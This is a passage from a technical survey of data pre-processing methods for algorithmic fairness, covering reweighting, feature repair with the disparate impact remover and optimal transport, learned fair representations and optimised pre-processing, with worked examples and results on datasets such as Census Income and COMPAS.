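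3. Give each positive record the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each negative record the weight 1/(1 + e^λ).
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 2.

Because the loop checks the model's predictions, it can correct a gap that the formula's weights would leave, but each pass requires another round of training.

Jiang and Nachum tested this with logistic regression on five datasets. On Census Income, their measure of demographic parity violation fell from 0.117 to 0.004, and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. When the classifier could not use group membership, the measure fell only to 0.033, with an error rate of 17.4%.

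The result on Communities and Crimes looks less successful. The measured gap fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. The task was to identify the 30% of communities with the most violent crime, so a model that labelled every community low-crime would have had about the same error rate and no gap. The post-processing method used for comparison had an even higher error rate, 32.1%.

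These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, which the method assumes are wrong. To test the method where the correct labels were known, Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to "2". An ordinary classifier trained on these labels got 88.2% of the test images right. With weights tuned so that it predicted "2" for 10% of images, it got 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a classifier trained on the correct labels. However, Jiang and Nachum knew that the true rate was 10%. Nobody knows what the groups' base rates would be in unbiased income or crime data, and the method derives them from the fairness measure that the developer chooses.

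Other schemes estimate the errors record by record. According to *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024), Adaptive Sensitive Reweighting weights records by how well they agree with the unobserved true labels. Fairness with Adaptive Weights gives each group the same total weight and sets each record's weight by how likely the model is to misclassify it.

### Weights from each record's influence

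Reweighing gives the same weight to every record with the same group and label, whether or not that record contributes to the gap. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, instead estimate each record's contribution. They suspect that wrong labels on some records cause much of the unfairness, so reducing the weight of those records should lower accuracy only slightly.

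Training the model again without each record would take too long. Li and Liu use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates the result without retraining. For any quantity f that depends on the model's parameters:

change in f if record i is removed ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on record i, ∇ is the gradient (the direction and rate of change as the parameters vary), and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. From right to left, ∇ℓᵢ measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far the parameters would move if the record were removed, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in f.

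Li and Liu calculate two influences for each training record: one on the gap between groups and one on the loss. They measure both on a validation set, which is separate from the training data. They then choose a reduction rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each record, which leaves it with a weight of 1 − rᵢ, by solving this linear programme:

- minimise the sum of all the reductions rᵢ;
- the estimated changes to the gap, rᵢ × (influence on gap), must add up to exactly minus the current gap;
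- the estimated changes to the loss, rᵢ × (influence on loss), must add up to zero or less.

If no solution exists, a second programme narrows the gap as far as it can within a limit on the total reduction.

Li and Liu prove that some reweighting narrows the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss, as long as the gap has room to shrink and the gradients of the gap and the loss do not lie along the same line. The guarantee covers only the estimates, which are accurate for removing one record but less so for the large groups of records that a real correction involves. Li and Liu therefore add two settings, tuned on the validation set, to loosen or tighten the constraints. The method also needs a loss function with a single minimum, so for neural networks they apply it only to the last layer.

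On Census Income and COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the method usually narrowed the equal opportunity gap with little or no loss of accuracy. Massaging, reweighing and preferential sampling gave unstable results and sometimes widened the gap. Closing the demographic parity gap completely does lower accuracy, because the groups' base rates differ.

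Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, calculate each record's influence on each group's loss. One version of their method finds the records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other group, and gives them all the same reduced weight. The second version sets a weight for each record by linear programming, much as Li and Liu do. With logistic regression on seven datasets and four fairness measures, the second version more than halved the measure in 19 of 28 combinations.

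IFFair and simpler weights perform more similarly than those counts suggest. Yang and colleagues tested a method related to reweighing that weights each record by the inverse frequency of its combination of group and label, which also gives positive and negative labels equal total weight. For a neural network on COMPAS, these weights cut the demographic parity gap from 16.0 points to 3.7, and accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.2%. IFFair cut the gap to 8.4 points and kept accuracy at 61.7%. However, it lowered the network's area under the ROC curve by 0.3 to 2.9 points on all seven datasets, which means the network became worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones.

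Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, avoid retraining. They select training records by their influence and adjust an already trained classifier as if it had been trained without them.

### Numerical outcomes

Reweighing counts how often each combination of group and label occurs, which doesn't work for outcomes such as a salary or a loan amount, because an exact value may occur only once. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, replace the counts with densities, which measure how crowded the data are around a value:

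W(a, y) = ρ(a) × ρ(y) / ρ(a, y)

Here a is the protected attribute, y is the outcome and ρ is the density. Xi and Yu estimate ρ either by counting the records within a fixed distance or by placing a small bell curve on each record and adding them up. Both methods also work when the protected attribute is a number, such as age.

They aim for separation, which means that among people with the same actual outcome, predictions don't depend on the group. For a yes-or-no label, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. They prove that the weights achieve separation on the training data if the other features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome. Under this assumption, the group carries no information about the outcome in the weighted data, so the model's predictions depend only on the other features. Among people with the same outcome,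 those features have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions do too.

With a yes-or-no label and a binary protected attribute, the method reduces to ordinary reweighing, and the two gave identical results on credit and heart disease data. The proof therefore also applies to reweighing. Equal error rates still leave a demographic parity gap when the base rates differ, so under the proof's assumption reweighing closes the equal opportunity gap (the difference in miss rates) in the model's predictions, not the demographic parity gap. Ionescu and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this. When group A had the higher base rate, the gap in miss rates shrank by about 80%, while the demographic parity gap shrank by half.

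Xi and Yu tested the method with linear regression. Their main measure compares how likely a prediction is in each group for people with the same outcome, and a value of 1 means no difference. For predicting law students' first-year grades, the measure fell from 1.24 to 1.03 with almost no change in error. For predicting crime rates in American communities, it fell from 1.58 to 1.10, and the share of variation that the model explained fell from 63% to 56%. Three earlier methods for fair regression did worse on this measure, but none was designed to achieve separation.

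The proof relies on a strong assumption. Among law students with the same grades, for example, admission test scores and family income would have to be distributed identically in every racial group. Separation also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it does not protect against bias in them.

### Why weights can fade in large neural networks

All of these schemes assume that changing a record's weight changes the model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this can fail for large neural networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed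 on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The explanation starts from the fact that a large network can classify every training record correctly. Let m be the margin, which measures how far a record's score lies on the right side of the cut-off. For large margins, the usual loss is about e^(−m). A weight w turns this into

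w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weight acts like a fixed handicap of ln w on the margin. For w = 256 the handicap is about 5.5. Once every record is on the right side, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the margins without limit, and a fixed handicap matters less and less. For linear models, earlier theory had shown that the boundary settles where it is as far as possible from the nearest records on each side. Its position depends on where those records are, so neither weighting nor copying them moves it.

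When a model can't fit every record, the weights determine where it makes mistakes. Logistic regression on a table of people usually can't fit every record. The neural network in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations was probably also too small to memorise its 7,000 training records, since weights affected it almost as much as they affected logistic regression.

Byrd and Lipton found ways to preserve some of the weights' effect. Stopping training early helps. The predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, so a language model fine-tuned for the usual three or four would still respond to the weights. A penalty on large parameters also restores part of the effect by preventing the margins from growing indefinitely, but the weights' influence then depends on the penalty's strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Deleting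 records from one class, however, changed the predictions. This suggests that if the resampling methods Kamiran and Calders describe were used with such networks, the deletions would have a lasting effect but the copies would not.

Later work has largely confirmed this. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave the finding a formal basis in margin theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of the weights faded in deep networks, but that they still corrected imbalances in traditional models.

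*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early benefit. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare ones from each other at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows in the labels, and weights speed up learning of the weak ones without changing the end point.

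A common compromise is to keep a large network as it is and retrain only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there but need to be larger than usual. Let π be the share of the rarer class, r = (1 − π)/π the usual weight for its records, and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of records. The weight that minimises the worse of the two classes' error rates is

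r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With 50,000 records, 100 parameters and a rarer class of 25%, the formula gives the rarer class a weight of 3.008 instead of the usual 3, so the usual weight is fine. With a rarer class of 20% and one parameter for every five records, it gives 7 instead of 4. Stromberg and colleagues derived the formula for an idealised distribution of data, but tests on photographs also showed that fewer records per parameter call for larger weights. Keeping all the records and weighting them gave lower error than cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one.

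The formula works only if δ is smaller than 2π. If only 5% of people have the label, the formula requires more than ten records per parameter. With fewer, no weight can make the two classes' error rates equal.

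## Repairing feature values

A developer can change the features instead of the labels or weights, so that a model can no longer predict from them which group a person belongs to. The crudest way is to delete columns. More careful methods keep the columns but alter their values, and learned representations replace the columns with new ones.

### Suppression

Suppression deletes the protected attribute, then the column most closely correlated with it, then the next, until the gap is small enough, so the only decision is when to stop.

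In the example of the ten job applicants, deleting the sex column leaves ethnicity, degree and job type, which still separate everyone who got the job from everyone who didn't. A flexible model could therefore reproduce all ten decisions and the 40-point gap. Job type is the column most closely correlated with sex, because all three education applicants are women and three of the four board applicants are men. If the analyst deletes it too, applicant 7, who was rejected, looks the same as applicants 1, 3 and 10, who all got the job. The most accurate remaining rule accepts her, gets nine of the ten labels right and reduces the gap to 20 points.

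Suppression deletes a whole column even when only part of its information concerns the group. Job type also helps to predict which women get hired, and deleting the column removes that information too. This loss probably explains why almost every other method in Kamiran and Calders' experiments beat suppression.

Courts have sometimes imposed suppression. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped a company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas in hiring because both correlated strongly with race. Suppression is the gentlest of these methods for the person concerned, because it removes information from their record without falsifying the rest.

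### Testing whether features reveal the group

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, keep the columns and change their values. Their method, known as the disparate impact remover, starts with a test of how well the features predict the protected attribute. The test uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

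balanced error rate = ½ × [P(guess "woman" | man) + P(guess "man" | woman)]

A value of 0.5 means that the prediction is no better than random guessing, and 0 means that the group can be predicted perfectly from the features. Among the ten applicants, predicting "woman" for education jobs and "man" for the others gives 0.2.

The link to disparate impact is that any decision rule also works as a guesser: call everyone it accepts a man and everyone it rejects a woman. If the rule accepts a share a of the women and b of the men, the balanced error rate of these guesses is (1 + a − b)/2. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule finds disparate impact when a is at most 0.8 × b. Substituting this gives

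balanced error rate ≤ 1/2 − a/8

If no predictor can guess a person's group with an error at or below the threshold, no rule that accepts a share a of the women has disparate impact. The recorded hiring decisions accept 40% of the women and 80% of the men, so guessing the group from these decisions gives an error of 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.45, so the data fail the test.

In practice, Feldman and colleagues train one classifier to guess the group, and a better one might guess more accurately. The threshold also depends on a. Suppose the lowest possible error is 0.46, which passes the test for a = 0.4. A stricter rule that accepts 4% of the women and 12% of the men also has an error of 0.46, yet it accepts women at a third of the men's rate. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as a falls, and point out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many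 minority applicants without hiring them.

### The disparate impact remover

If the data fail the test, the remover changes each numerical column in three steps:

1. Find the value's rank within the person's own group.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
3. Replace the original value with the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.

Let F_s(y) be the share of group s with a value of y or less, and let F_s⁻¹(u) be the value at rank u in that group. The repaired value of y is the median of F_g⁻¹(F_s(y)) over all groups g. Here is the calculation for the test scores of five men and five women.

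| Rank within group | Men | Women | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Second | 66 | 50 | 58 |
| Middle | 72 | 60 | 66 |
| Fourth | 80 | 68 | 74 |
| Highest | 92 | 84 | 88 |

With a pass mark of 65, four men and two women pass on the original scores, and three men and three women pass on the repaired ones. The man who scored 66 now has 58 and fails, while the woman who scored 60 now has 66 and passes. The repaired scores still help to predict the label because the order within each sex is unchanged. But a man and a woman who both scored 60 now have repaired scores 16 points apart.

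Partial repair moves each value only part of the way. The geometric version uses a setting λ between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the man who scored 60 gets 55 and the woman gets 63. The difference between the sexes halves at every rank, and three men and two women pass. A combinatorial version moves through the values that already occur in the data, so it never produces a value such as 1.5 children, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. The two versions gave similar results in Feldman and colleagues' tests.

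A repaired record looks normal, with the same columns and units, but its values no longer describe the person accurately. In the Census Income dataset, full repair would move the average working week for both men and women to the midpoint between them, 39.4 hours, so people's records would show hours they never worked.

The repair also requires each new applicant's group, since it repairs the same score differently for men and women. Feldman and colleagues raise the legal difficulty through *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which an employer had set aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact. The Supreme Court found that doing so was disparate treatment of the majority. One way around this is to rank people within groups that the law doesn't protect. Texas, for example, admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, and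 a student's school correlates with race.

Feldman and colleagues tested the remover on Census Income, German Credit and the 118 exam results from the *Ricci* case. All three failed the 80% rule before repair and could pass it afterwards. On Census Income, full repair lowered balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error rate, here for predicting the label) from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Repairing Census Income for sex and race together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two single repairs. They think this is partly because the dataset is large enough to keep every subgroup sizeable. Some partial repairs overshot and gave the minority group the higher rate of positive predictions.

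At any level of fairness, the remover was also more accurate than the earlier methods they compared it with, including Kamiran and Calders' relabelling. Part of that advantage came from the classifiers, which weighted positive and negative labels equally. Even before any repair, their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the earlier studies' version. They had also deleted every column with unordered categories, because the remover can't rank them, so the data had already undergone some suppression before repair.

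The remover changes feature values but not labels, so its effect can only be measured in the trained model's predictions. Oldfield and colleagues found that the ratio of women's to men's base rate on Census Income was 0.36 both before and after repair, because base rates are calculated from the labels.

### What features reveal together

The proof that full repair hides the group applies only to a single column. With several columns, the remover repairs each one separately, so the group can still be predictable from a combination of columns even when no single column reveals it.

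Suppose four men and four women take two tests. Two men score 90 on both tests and the other two score 50 on both. Two women score 90 on the first and 50 on the second, and the other two score the reverse. On each test, half the men and half the women score 90, so the remover changes nothing. Yet anyone can identify the men, because their two scores match. An employer who requires an average of 80 would accept two men and no women.

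Repairing each column makes the groups' average scores equal in a model that adds up weighted features. In the example, men and women both average 70, but individual men's averages are spread between 50 and 90, while every woman's is exactly 70. Any cut-off above 70 therefore excludes all the women.

### Moving whole records with optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, and it allows a repair to move all the features at once. Gordaliza and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name "total repair". De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, describe the procedure:

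1. Calculate the squared distance between every person in one group and every person in the other, using all the features to be repaired.
2. Use a linear programme to match the two groups so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.
3. Move each matched pair to a point between them, weighted by the size of the groups.

The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. With one feature and groups of equal size, the procedure gives the same result as the remover. In the example with two tests, every man is equally far from every woman, so any matching is optimal. One such matching moves the pairs to (90, 70), (70, 90), (70, 50) and (50, 70). Each point now holds one man and one woman, and the rule that requires an average of 80 accepts two men and two women. However, the two men who both had (90, 90) now have different records.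 When the groups differ in size, the programme may also match one person to several partners, which splits that person's record into several partial ones.

Gordaliza and colleagues proved that this repair reduces accuracy by at most a constant times a measure of how far apart the groups were. The matching covers only people in the training data, so a new applicant has no partner. Recomputing the matching for each new batch takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records. De-Diego and colleagues instead fit a smooth function that agrees with the matching on the training data and extends it to new people. The function also preserves the many-dimensional counterpart of rank order, meaning that no reshuffling of partners would lower the total transport cost.

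On German Credit, again with age as the protected attribute, the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions improved for at least one of three classifiers, and accuracy didn't change. The test repaired only one column, the credit amount, so it didn't show whether repairing several columns together helps.

Comparing every pair of records also takes a lot of memory. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) avoids this by working on small random batches. Its fairness tests repaired all the features together. The ratio in the table is one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's, so 1 means equal rates.

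| Data and protected attribute | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | 1.955 | 1.011 | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Census Income, race | 0.613 | 0.985 | 80.8% | 79.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 1.973 | 1.018 | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Law school, sex | 0.938 | 0.996 | 63.1% | 62.7% |

Repair worsened predictions much more for crime rates in American communities. The gap between the groups' average predictions fell from 0.21 to zero, but the mean squared error doubled. Several alternatives that train neural networks to find the barycentre kept more accuracy but removed less of the gap. One of them left the ratio for sex on Census Income at 1.46, with an accuracy of 80.6%. A version that moved features and labels together ranked best on average among the six methods, though only narrowly.

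Montesuma later trained a single network that can move records to a barycentre with any weighting of the groups (*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, 2026). A developer can then bring the target closer to one group without solving the problem again. In tests with logistic regression trained on the repaired data, most ways of computing the barycentre improved fairness. The results again differed clearly between neural methods and methods that work directly on the records.

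Total repair also removes differences that have a legitimate explanation. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) repair features within groups of people who share an unprotected attribute, such as education, much as local massaging corrects each university programme separately. They work out the repair on a small research sample and apply it to a large archive. This takes much less computation but assumes that the archive follows the same distribution as the sample. The method worked well on simulated data and on Census Income.

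*OT-FairBoost* (2026) cautions that these repairs don't in general guarantee that a model trained on the repaired data will be fair. In theory, a complete joint repair guarantees a demographic parity gap of zero, because predictions made only from features that are independent of the group are also independent of it. The guarantee fails if the repair is partial, the model also uses unrepaired columns, or the repair fits new people badly. It also doesn't extend to the equal opportunity gap, since the repair ignores the labels.

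### Learned fair representations

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) replace the original columns with a new representation. They imagine an impartial body that converts people's records and companies that build their models only on the converted records.

The conversion relies on a set of prototypes, which are invented people described by the same features as real ones. A person x gets a probability of belonging to each prototype v_k, and the probability is higher the closer the two are:

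P(k | x) = e^(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ e^(−d(x, v_j))

Here d is a weighted squared distance. Someone at distances 0.5, 1 and 3 from three prototypes gets the probabilities 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, and these three numbers become the person's record. The model gives each prototype a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores, weighted by these probabilities. If the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the prediction for this person is 0.68.

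Training chooses the prototypes' positions, their scores and the weights in the distance. It minimises A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y, where the A's set the balance between three losses:

- L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to that prototype.
- L_x is the squared error when the original features are rebuilt as an average of the prototypes, weighted by the person's probabilities.
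- L_y is the usual prediction loss against the recorded labels.

If L_z is zero, both groups have the same average prediction, because a prediction is a weighted sum of the probabilities. The share of each group above a cut-off can still differ, as it did with the two tests. Suppose half the men belong entirely to prototype 1 and half entirely to prototype 2, while every woman is split evenly between them. The average probabilities are the same for men and women, so L_z is zero. But if the prototypes score 1 and 0, a cut-off of 0.6 accepts half the men and none of the women. Replacing each person's probabilities with a single prototype drawn at random would prevent this, but it would also make individual decisions partly random.

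Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, Census Income and the hospital records of 147,473 patients. In the hospital data, the protected attribute was being over 65. They measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' average predictions. The method made this difference very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. On Census Income, the groups' average probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027. Relabelling with naive Bayes worked well on Census Income but much less well on the hospital data.

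They also took a representation trained to predict income and used it to predict age. Compared with using the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by sex fell by more than 97%.

*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) replaces the prototypes with two competing models. A generator produces the new representation, and a critic compares its distribution across groups, which is a stricter check than matching averages. In tests on four datasets, the representations remained useful for purposes such as predicting credit risk, including where deleting the protected attribute was not enough.

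Neither kind of representation is as readable as a table. With prototypes, an analyst can at least look up the invented people and report that an applicant is 59% like one of them. But the applicant could not check the numbers 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 against their own income or job history. Rebuilding the features from these probabilities gives a blend of prototypes, and quite different people can end up with nearly the same blend.

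## Optimised pre-processing

Unlike learned representations, optimised pre-processing, which Calmon and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the original columns but changes the values in them, including the label. It looks for changes that bring the groups' base rates close together, alter no individual's record too much and otherwise keep the dataset as close as possible to the original.

Optimised pre-processing rewrites records partly at random. For every combination of group, features and label, it calculates the probability of each record that such a person could end up with. For example, a rejected woman with a university degree might have a 0.7 probability of keeping her record and a 0.3 probability of having only her label changed to "hired". A random draw then decides her new record, but her sex stays the same. The label must be a yes-or-no outcome, and each feature needs a limited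 set of values, so the analyst first sorts numbers such as age into bands.

### The optimisation problem

Write X and Y for the original features and label, X′ and Y′ for the rewritten ones, and S for the group. The unknowns are the probabilities P(x′, y′ | s, x, y). The method chooses them to:

- minimise Δ, the distance between the distribution of (X′, Y′) and the distribution of (X, Y);
- keep |P(Y′ = y | S = s) / P(Y′ = y | S = t) − 1| at or below ε, for every pair of groups s and t and for both labels y;
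- keep the expected value of δ, the cost of changing (x, y) into (X′, Y′), at or below a cap c, for every combination of s, x and y.

Δ measures how much usefulness the data lose when they are rewritten. If it is small, a model trained on the rewritten data should on average resemble one trained on the original data. Δ can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each record's probabilities under the original and rewritten distributions. Δ leaves out the group column, so the link between group and label can weaken while the link between features and label stays.

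The ratio cap ε limits the gap between groups. With ε = 0.1, no group's rate of either label may be more than 1.1 times another's. Calmon and colleagues chose a ratio because of the 80% rule, and warn that it can be needlessly strict when rates are low. Rates of 1% and 1.2% break this cap although they are only 0.2 percentage points apart. With several protected attributes, the cap covers every combination of them, such as Black women and white men. The method therefore can't close the gap between the sexes by widening the gap between ethnic groups, as relabelling did with the job applicants.

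In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, an earlier version of the paper, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) also compare each group with a target rate instead of with the other groups. This requires fewer constraints when there are many groups, but someone has to choose the target. They used the overall rate in the data and admit that this may perpetuate existing bias.

They also relate the ratio to how accurately someone could guess a person's group from the outcome. Among the ten job applicants, guessing "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected is right seven times, while always guessing "man" is right five times, so knowing the outcome makes the guesses 1.4 times as accurate. Their proof implies that, whatever target the analyst picks, at least one group's hiring or rejection rate differs from it by at least 40%.

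The distortion δ is zero for an unchanged record, and the analyst sets its value for every possible change. A very high value almost rules out a change. If δ is 10,000 and the cap is 0.4, the change can happen with a probability of at most 0.00004. The cap applies separately to each combination of group, features and label, because an average over the whole population could hide large changes to records with rare combinations.

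Without the distortion cap, an optimal solution would be to replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. The overall distribution would stay the same, so Δ would be zero, and every group would have the same positive rate. But an applicant's own qualifications would play no part in the decision.

### The ten job applicants again

Suppose we ignore the applicants' features and change only the labels. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job. Let δ be 1 if a label changes and 0 if it doesn't, so c is the maximum allowed probability of changing any person's label. The table gives the smallest changes that meet each requirement and keep the overall hiring rate at 60%, which makes Δ zero.

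| Requirement | Chance that a rejected woman becomes hired | Chance that a hired man becomes rejected | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.333 | 0.250 | 60% | 60% |
| Hiring rates within a ratio of 1.1 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 57.1% | 62.9% |
| Hiring and rejection rates within a ratio of 1.1 | 0.302 | 0.226 | 58.1% | 61.9% |

The last row corresponds to ε = 0.1, since the cap covers both labels. Rejection rates need the larger change because they start further apart, at 60% for women and 20% for men.

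If c is 0.2, the closest possible hiring rates are 52% for women and 64% for men. The men's hiring rate is then 1.23 times the women's, and the women's rejection rate is 1.33 times the men's. Both ratios exceed the cap of 1.1, so the problem has no solution. It becomes solvable when c reaches about 0.257. At 0.26, the method can meet the cap only if the overall hiring rate falls to 57.6%, and from 0.302 upwards it can keep that rate at 60%.

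Raising c further brings no benefit here and risks unnecessary label changes, which only the distortion cap prevents. Δ compares whole datasets and doesn't count how many people's labels changed. For example, promoting half of the rejected women and demoting a quarter of the hired women also gives women a 60% hiring rate and a Δ of zero, but it changes twice as many women's labels as necessary.

### Why the problem is convex

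In a convex problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so standard software can find it reliably. This problem is convex because everything in it depends on weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, with weights that come from the data. For example, the women's new hiring rate is 0.4 times the chance that a hired woman stays hired plus 0.6 times the chance that a rejected woman becomes hired. The expected distortion is also a weighted sum of these probabilities.

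Multiplying out the ratio cap gives P(Y′ = y | s) ≤ (1 + ε) × P(Y′ = y | t) and a matching lower limit, both of which are linear. Total variation is a convex function of the new distribution, and so is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the earlier version of the paper used for one dataset.

Convexity doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) analyses a related problem and proves that no solution exists if the allowed distortion is below a certain minimum. Above this minimum, allowing more distortion steadily reduces the remaining discrimination, up to a limit.

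### Rewriting new people's records

The trained model will receive new people whose records also need rewriting, but they have no label yet. The method therefore averages the lists for the two possible labels:

P(x′ | s, x) = Σ P(x′, y′ | s, x, y) × P(y | s, x), summed over y and y′

Suppose that 60% of young defendants from one group reoffended, and that those who reoffended move into the middle age band with probability 0.2 and those who didn't with probability 0.05. A new young defendant from this group then moves with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Both factors in the formula depend on s, so transforming a new person's data requires knowing their group. The cap on that person's expected distortion is the average of the caps for the two labels, also weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

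The model also needs the group. In the example below, the groups are the same size, the only remaining feature is either A or B, and the groups have exactly equal positive rates in the rewritten data.

| Feature value | Share of men | Men's positive rate | Share of women | Women's positive rate | Rate in both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 20% | 100% | 76% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 44% |

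Men's overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and women's is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. A model that has the group column can learn the separate rates and give both groups an average prediction of 60%. A model without it learns 76% for A and 44% for B, so its average prediction is 69.6% for men and 50.4% for women, a ratio of 1.38.

Equal average predictions don't guarantee equal acceptance rates here either. With a cut-off of 60%, the model that uses group membership would accept 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

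If the law or the developer rules out using the group in the model, the guarantee holds only if the group gives no further information about Y′ once X′ is known. Adding this condition multiplies two sets of unknowns together, so the problem is no longer convex. Calmon and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. The first keeps the original relationship between features and labels and optimises only how the features change, but the problem may then have no solution. The second alternates between the two sets of unknowns, optimising one while holding the other fixed, but it may not find the best solution.

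Withholding the group from the model also limits what the rewritten training data can achieve. If Δ is exactly zero, the features and labels have the same joint distribution as in the original data, so a model that never sees the group learns the same thing from either dataset. Any improvement must then come from rewriting the new people's features.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The method treats the frequencies in the training data as the true probabilities. Calmon and colleagues prove that with n records, the ratio and Δ on new data exceed the values set in training by at most a constant times

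√[(m/n) × ln(1 + n/m) + (1/n) × ln(1/β)]

with probability 1 − β. Here m is the number of distinct records that could exist, counting every combination of group, features and label. The constant depends on the rarest combination of group and label and grows as that combination gets rarer. The distortion cap needs no such allowance, because it limits the probabilities themselves and doesn't depend on how common each kind of person is.

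Calmon and colleagues used the COMPAS data in their tests. The earlier version of the paper sorts charges into two categories and age and prior offences into three each, which makes 18 combinations. With two labels and two races, m is 72. For the 7,214 records, the first term is about 0.21 before the constant. This is already more than the values of ε they chose, 0.05 and 0.1, so the formula is little help in estimating the error on this dataset. It is mainly useful for showing how the error grows with m. Five more yes-or-no features would raise m to 2,304 and the first term to 0.67.

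### Experiments on COMPAS and Census Income

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, and on 32,561 records from Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute. They used charge severity, number of prior crimes and age band as the features for COMPAS, and only age in decades and years of education for Census Income.

On COMPAS, moving a defendant to the next band for age or prior crimes carried a penalty of 1, and changing the severity of the charge carried a penalty of 2. Moving more than one band carried a penalty of 10,000, as did changing a label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". The reverse label change carried a penalty of 2. The feature penalties were squared before being added up, and the expected total was capped at 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for white defendants. Under the higher cap, a felony could become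 a misdemeanour with a probability of at most 0.1 if nothing else changed.

On Census Income they capped probabilities directly:

- at most 10% for lowering someone's income label without changing their age;
- at most 5% for moving someone's age by one decade;
- zero for larger changes in age, any loss of education, or a gain of more than a year.

Raising someone's income label without changing their age cost nothing.

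For each dataset, they trained logistic regression and a random forest on the rewritten records and compared the results with those from the original data, the data without the protected attribute, and Zemel and colleagues' learned representations. They measured discrimination as the ratio between the groups' average predictions, minus 1, and performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

The method brought discrimination close to the chosen ε on COMPAS and moved it towards ε on Census Income, with some loss of AUC. On COMPAS, dropping race reduced discrimination with almost no loss of AUC, but much discrimination remained. Learned representations reduced it further, with a smaller loss of AUC than optimised pre-processing. Calmon and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because their method must keep the original columns and respect the distortion limits, and that looser limits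 would improve accuracy.

On Census Income, learned fair representations (LFR) reduced discrimination only slightly when Calmon and colleagues used the settings that Zemel and colleagues recommended. Other settings reached low discrimination, but with a large loss of AUC. Calmon and colleagues therefore write that "we do not claim that our method outperforms LFR". They do claim that their method is easier to control, because the analyst directly sets the permitted discrimination and the limits on individual changes.

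### What the rewriting did to the records

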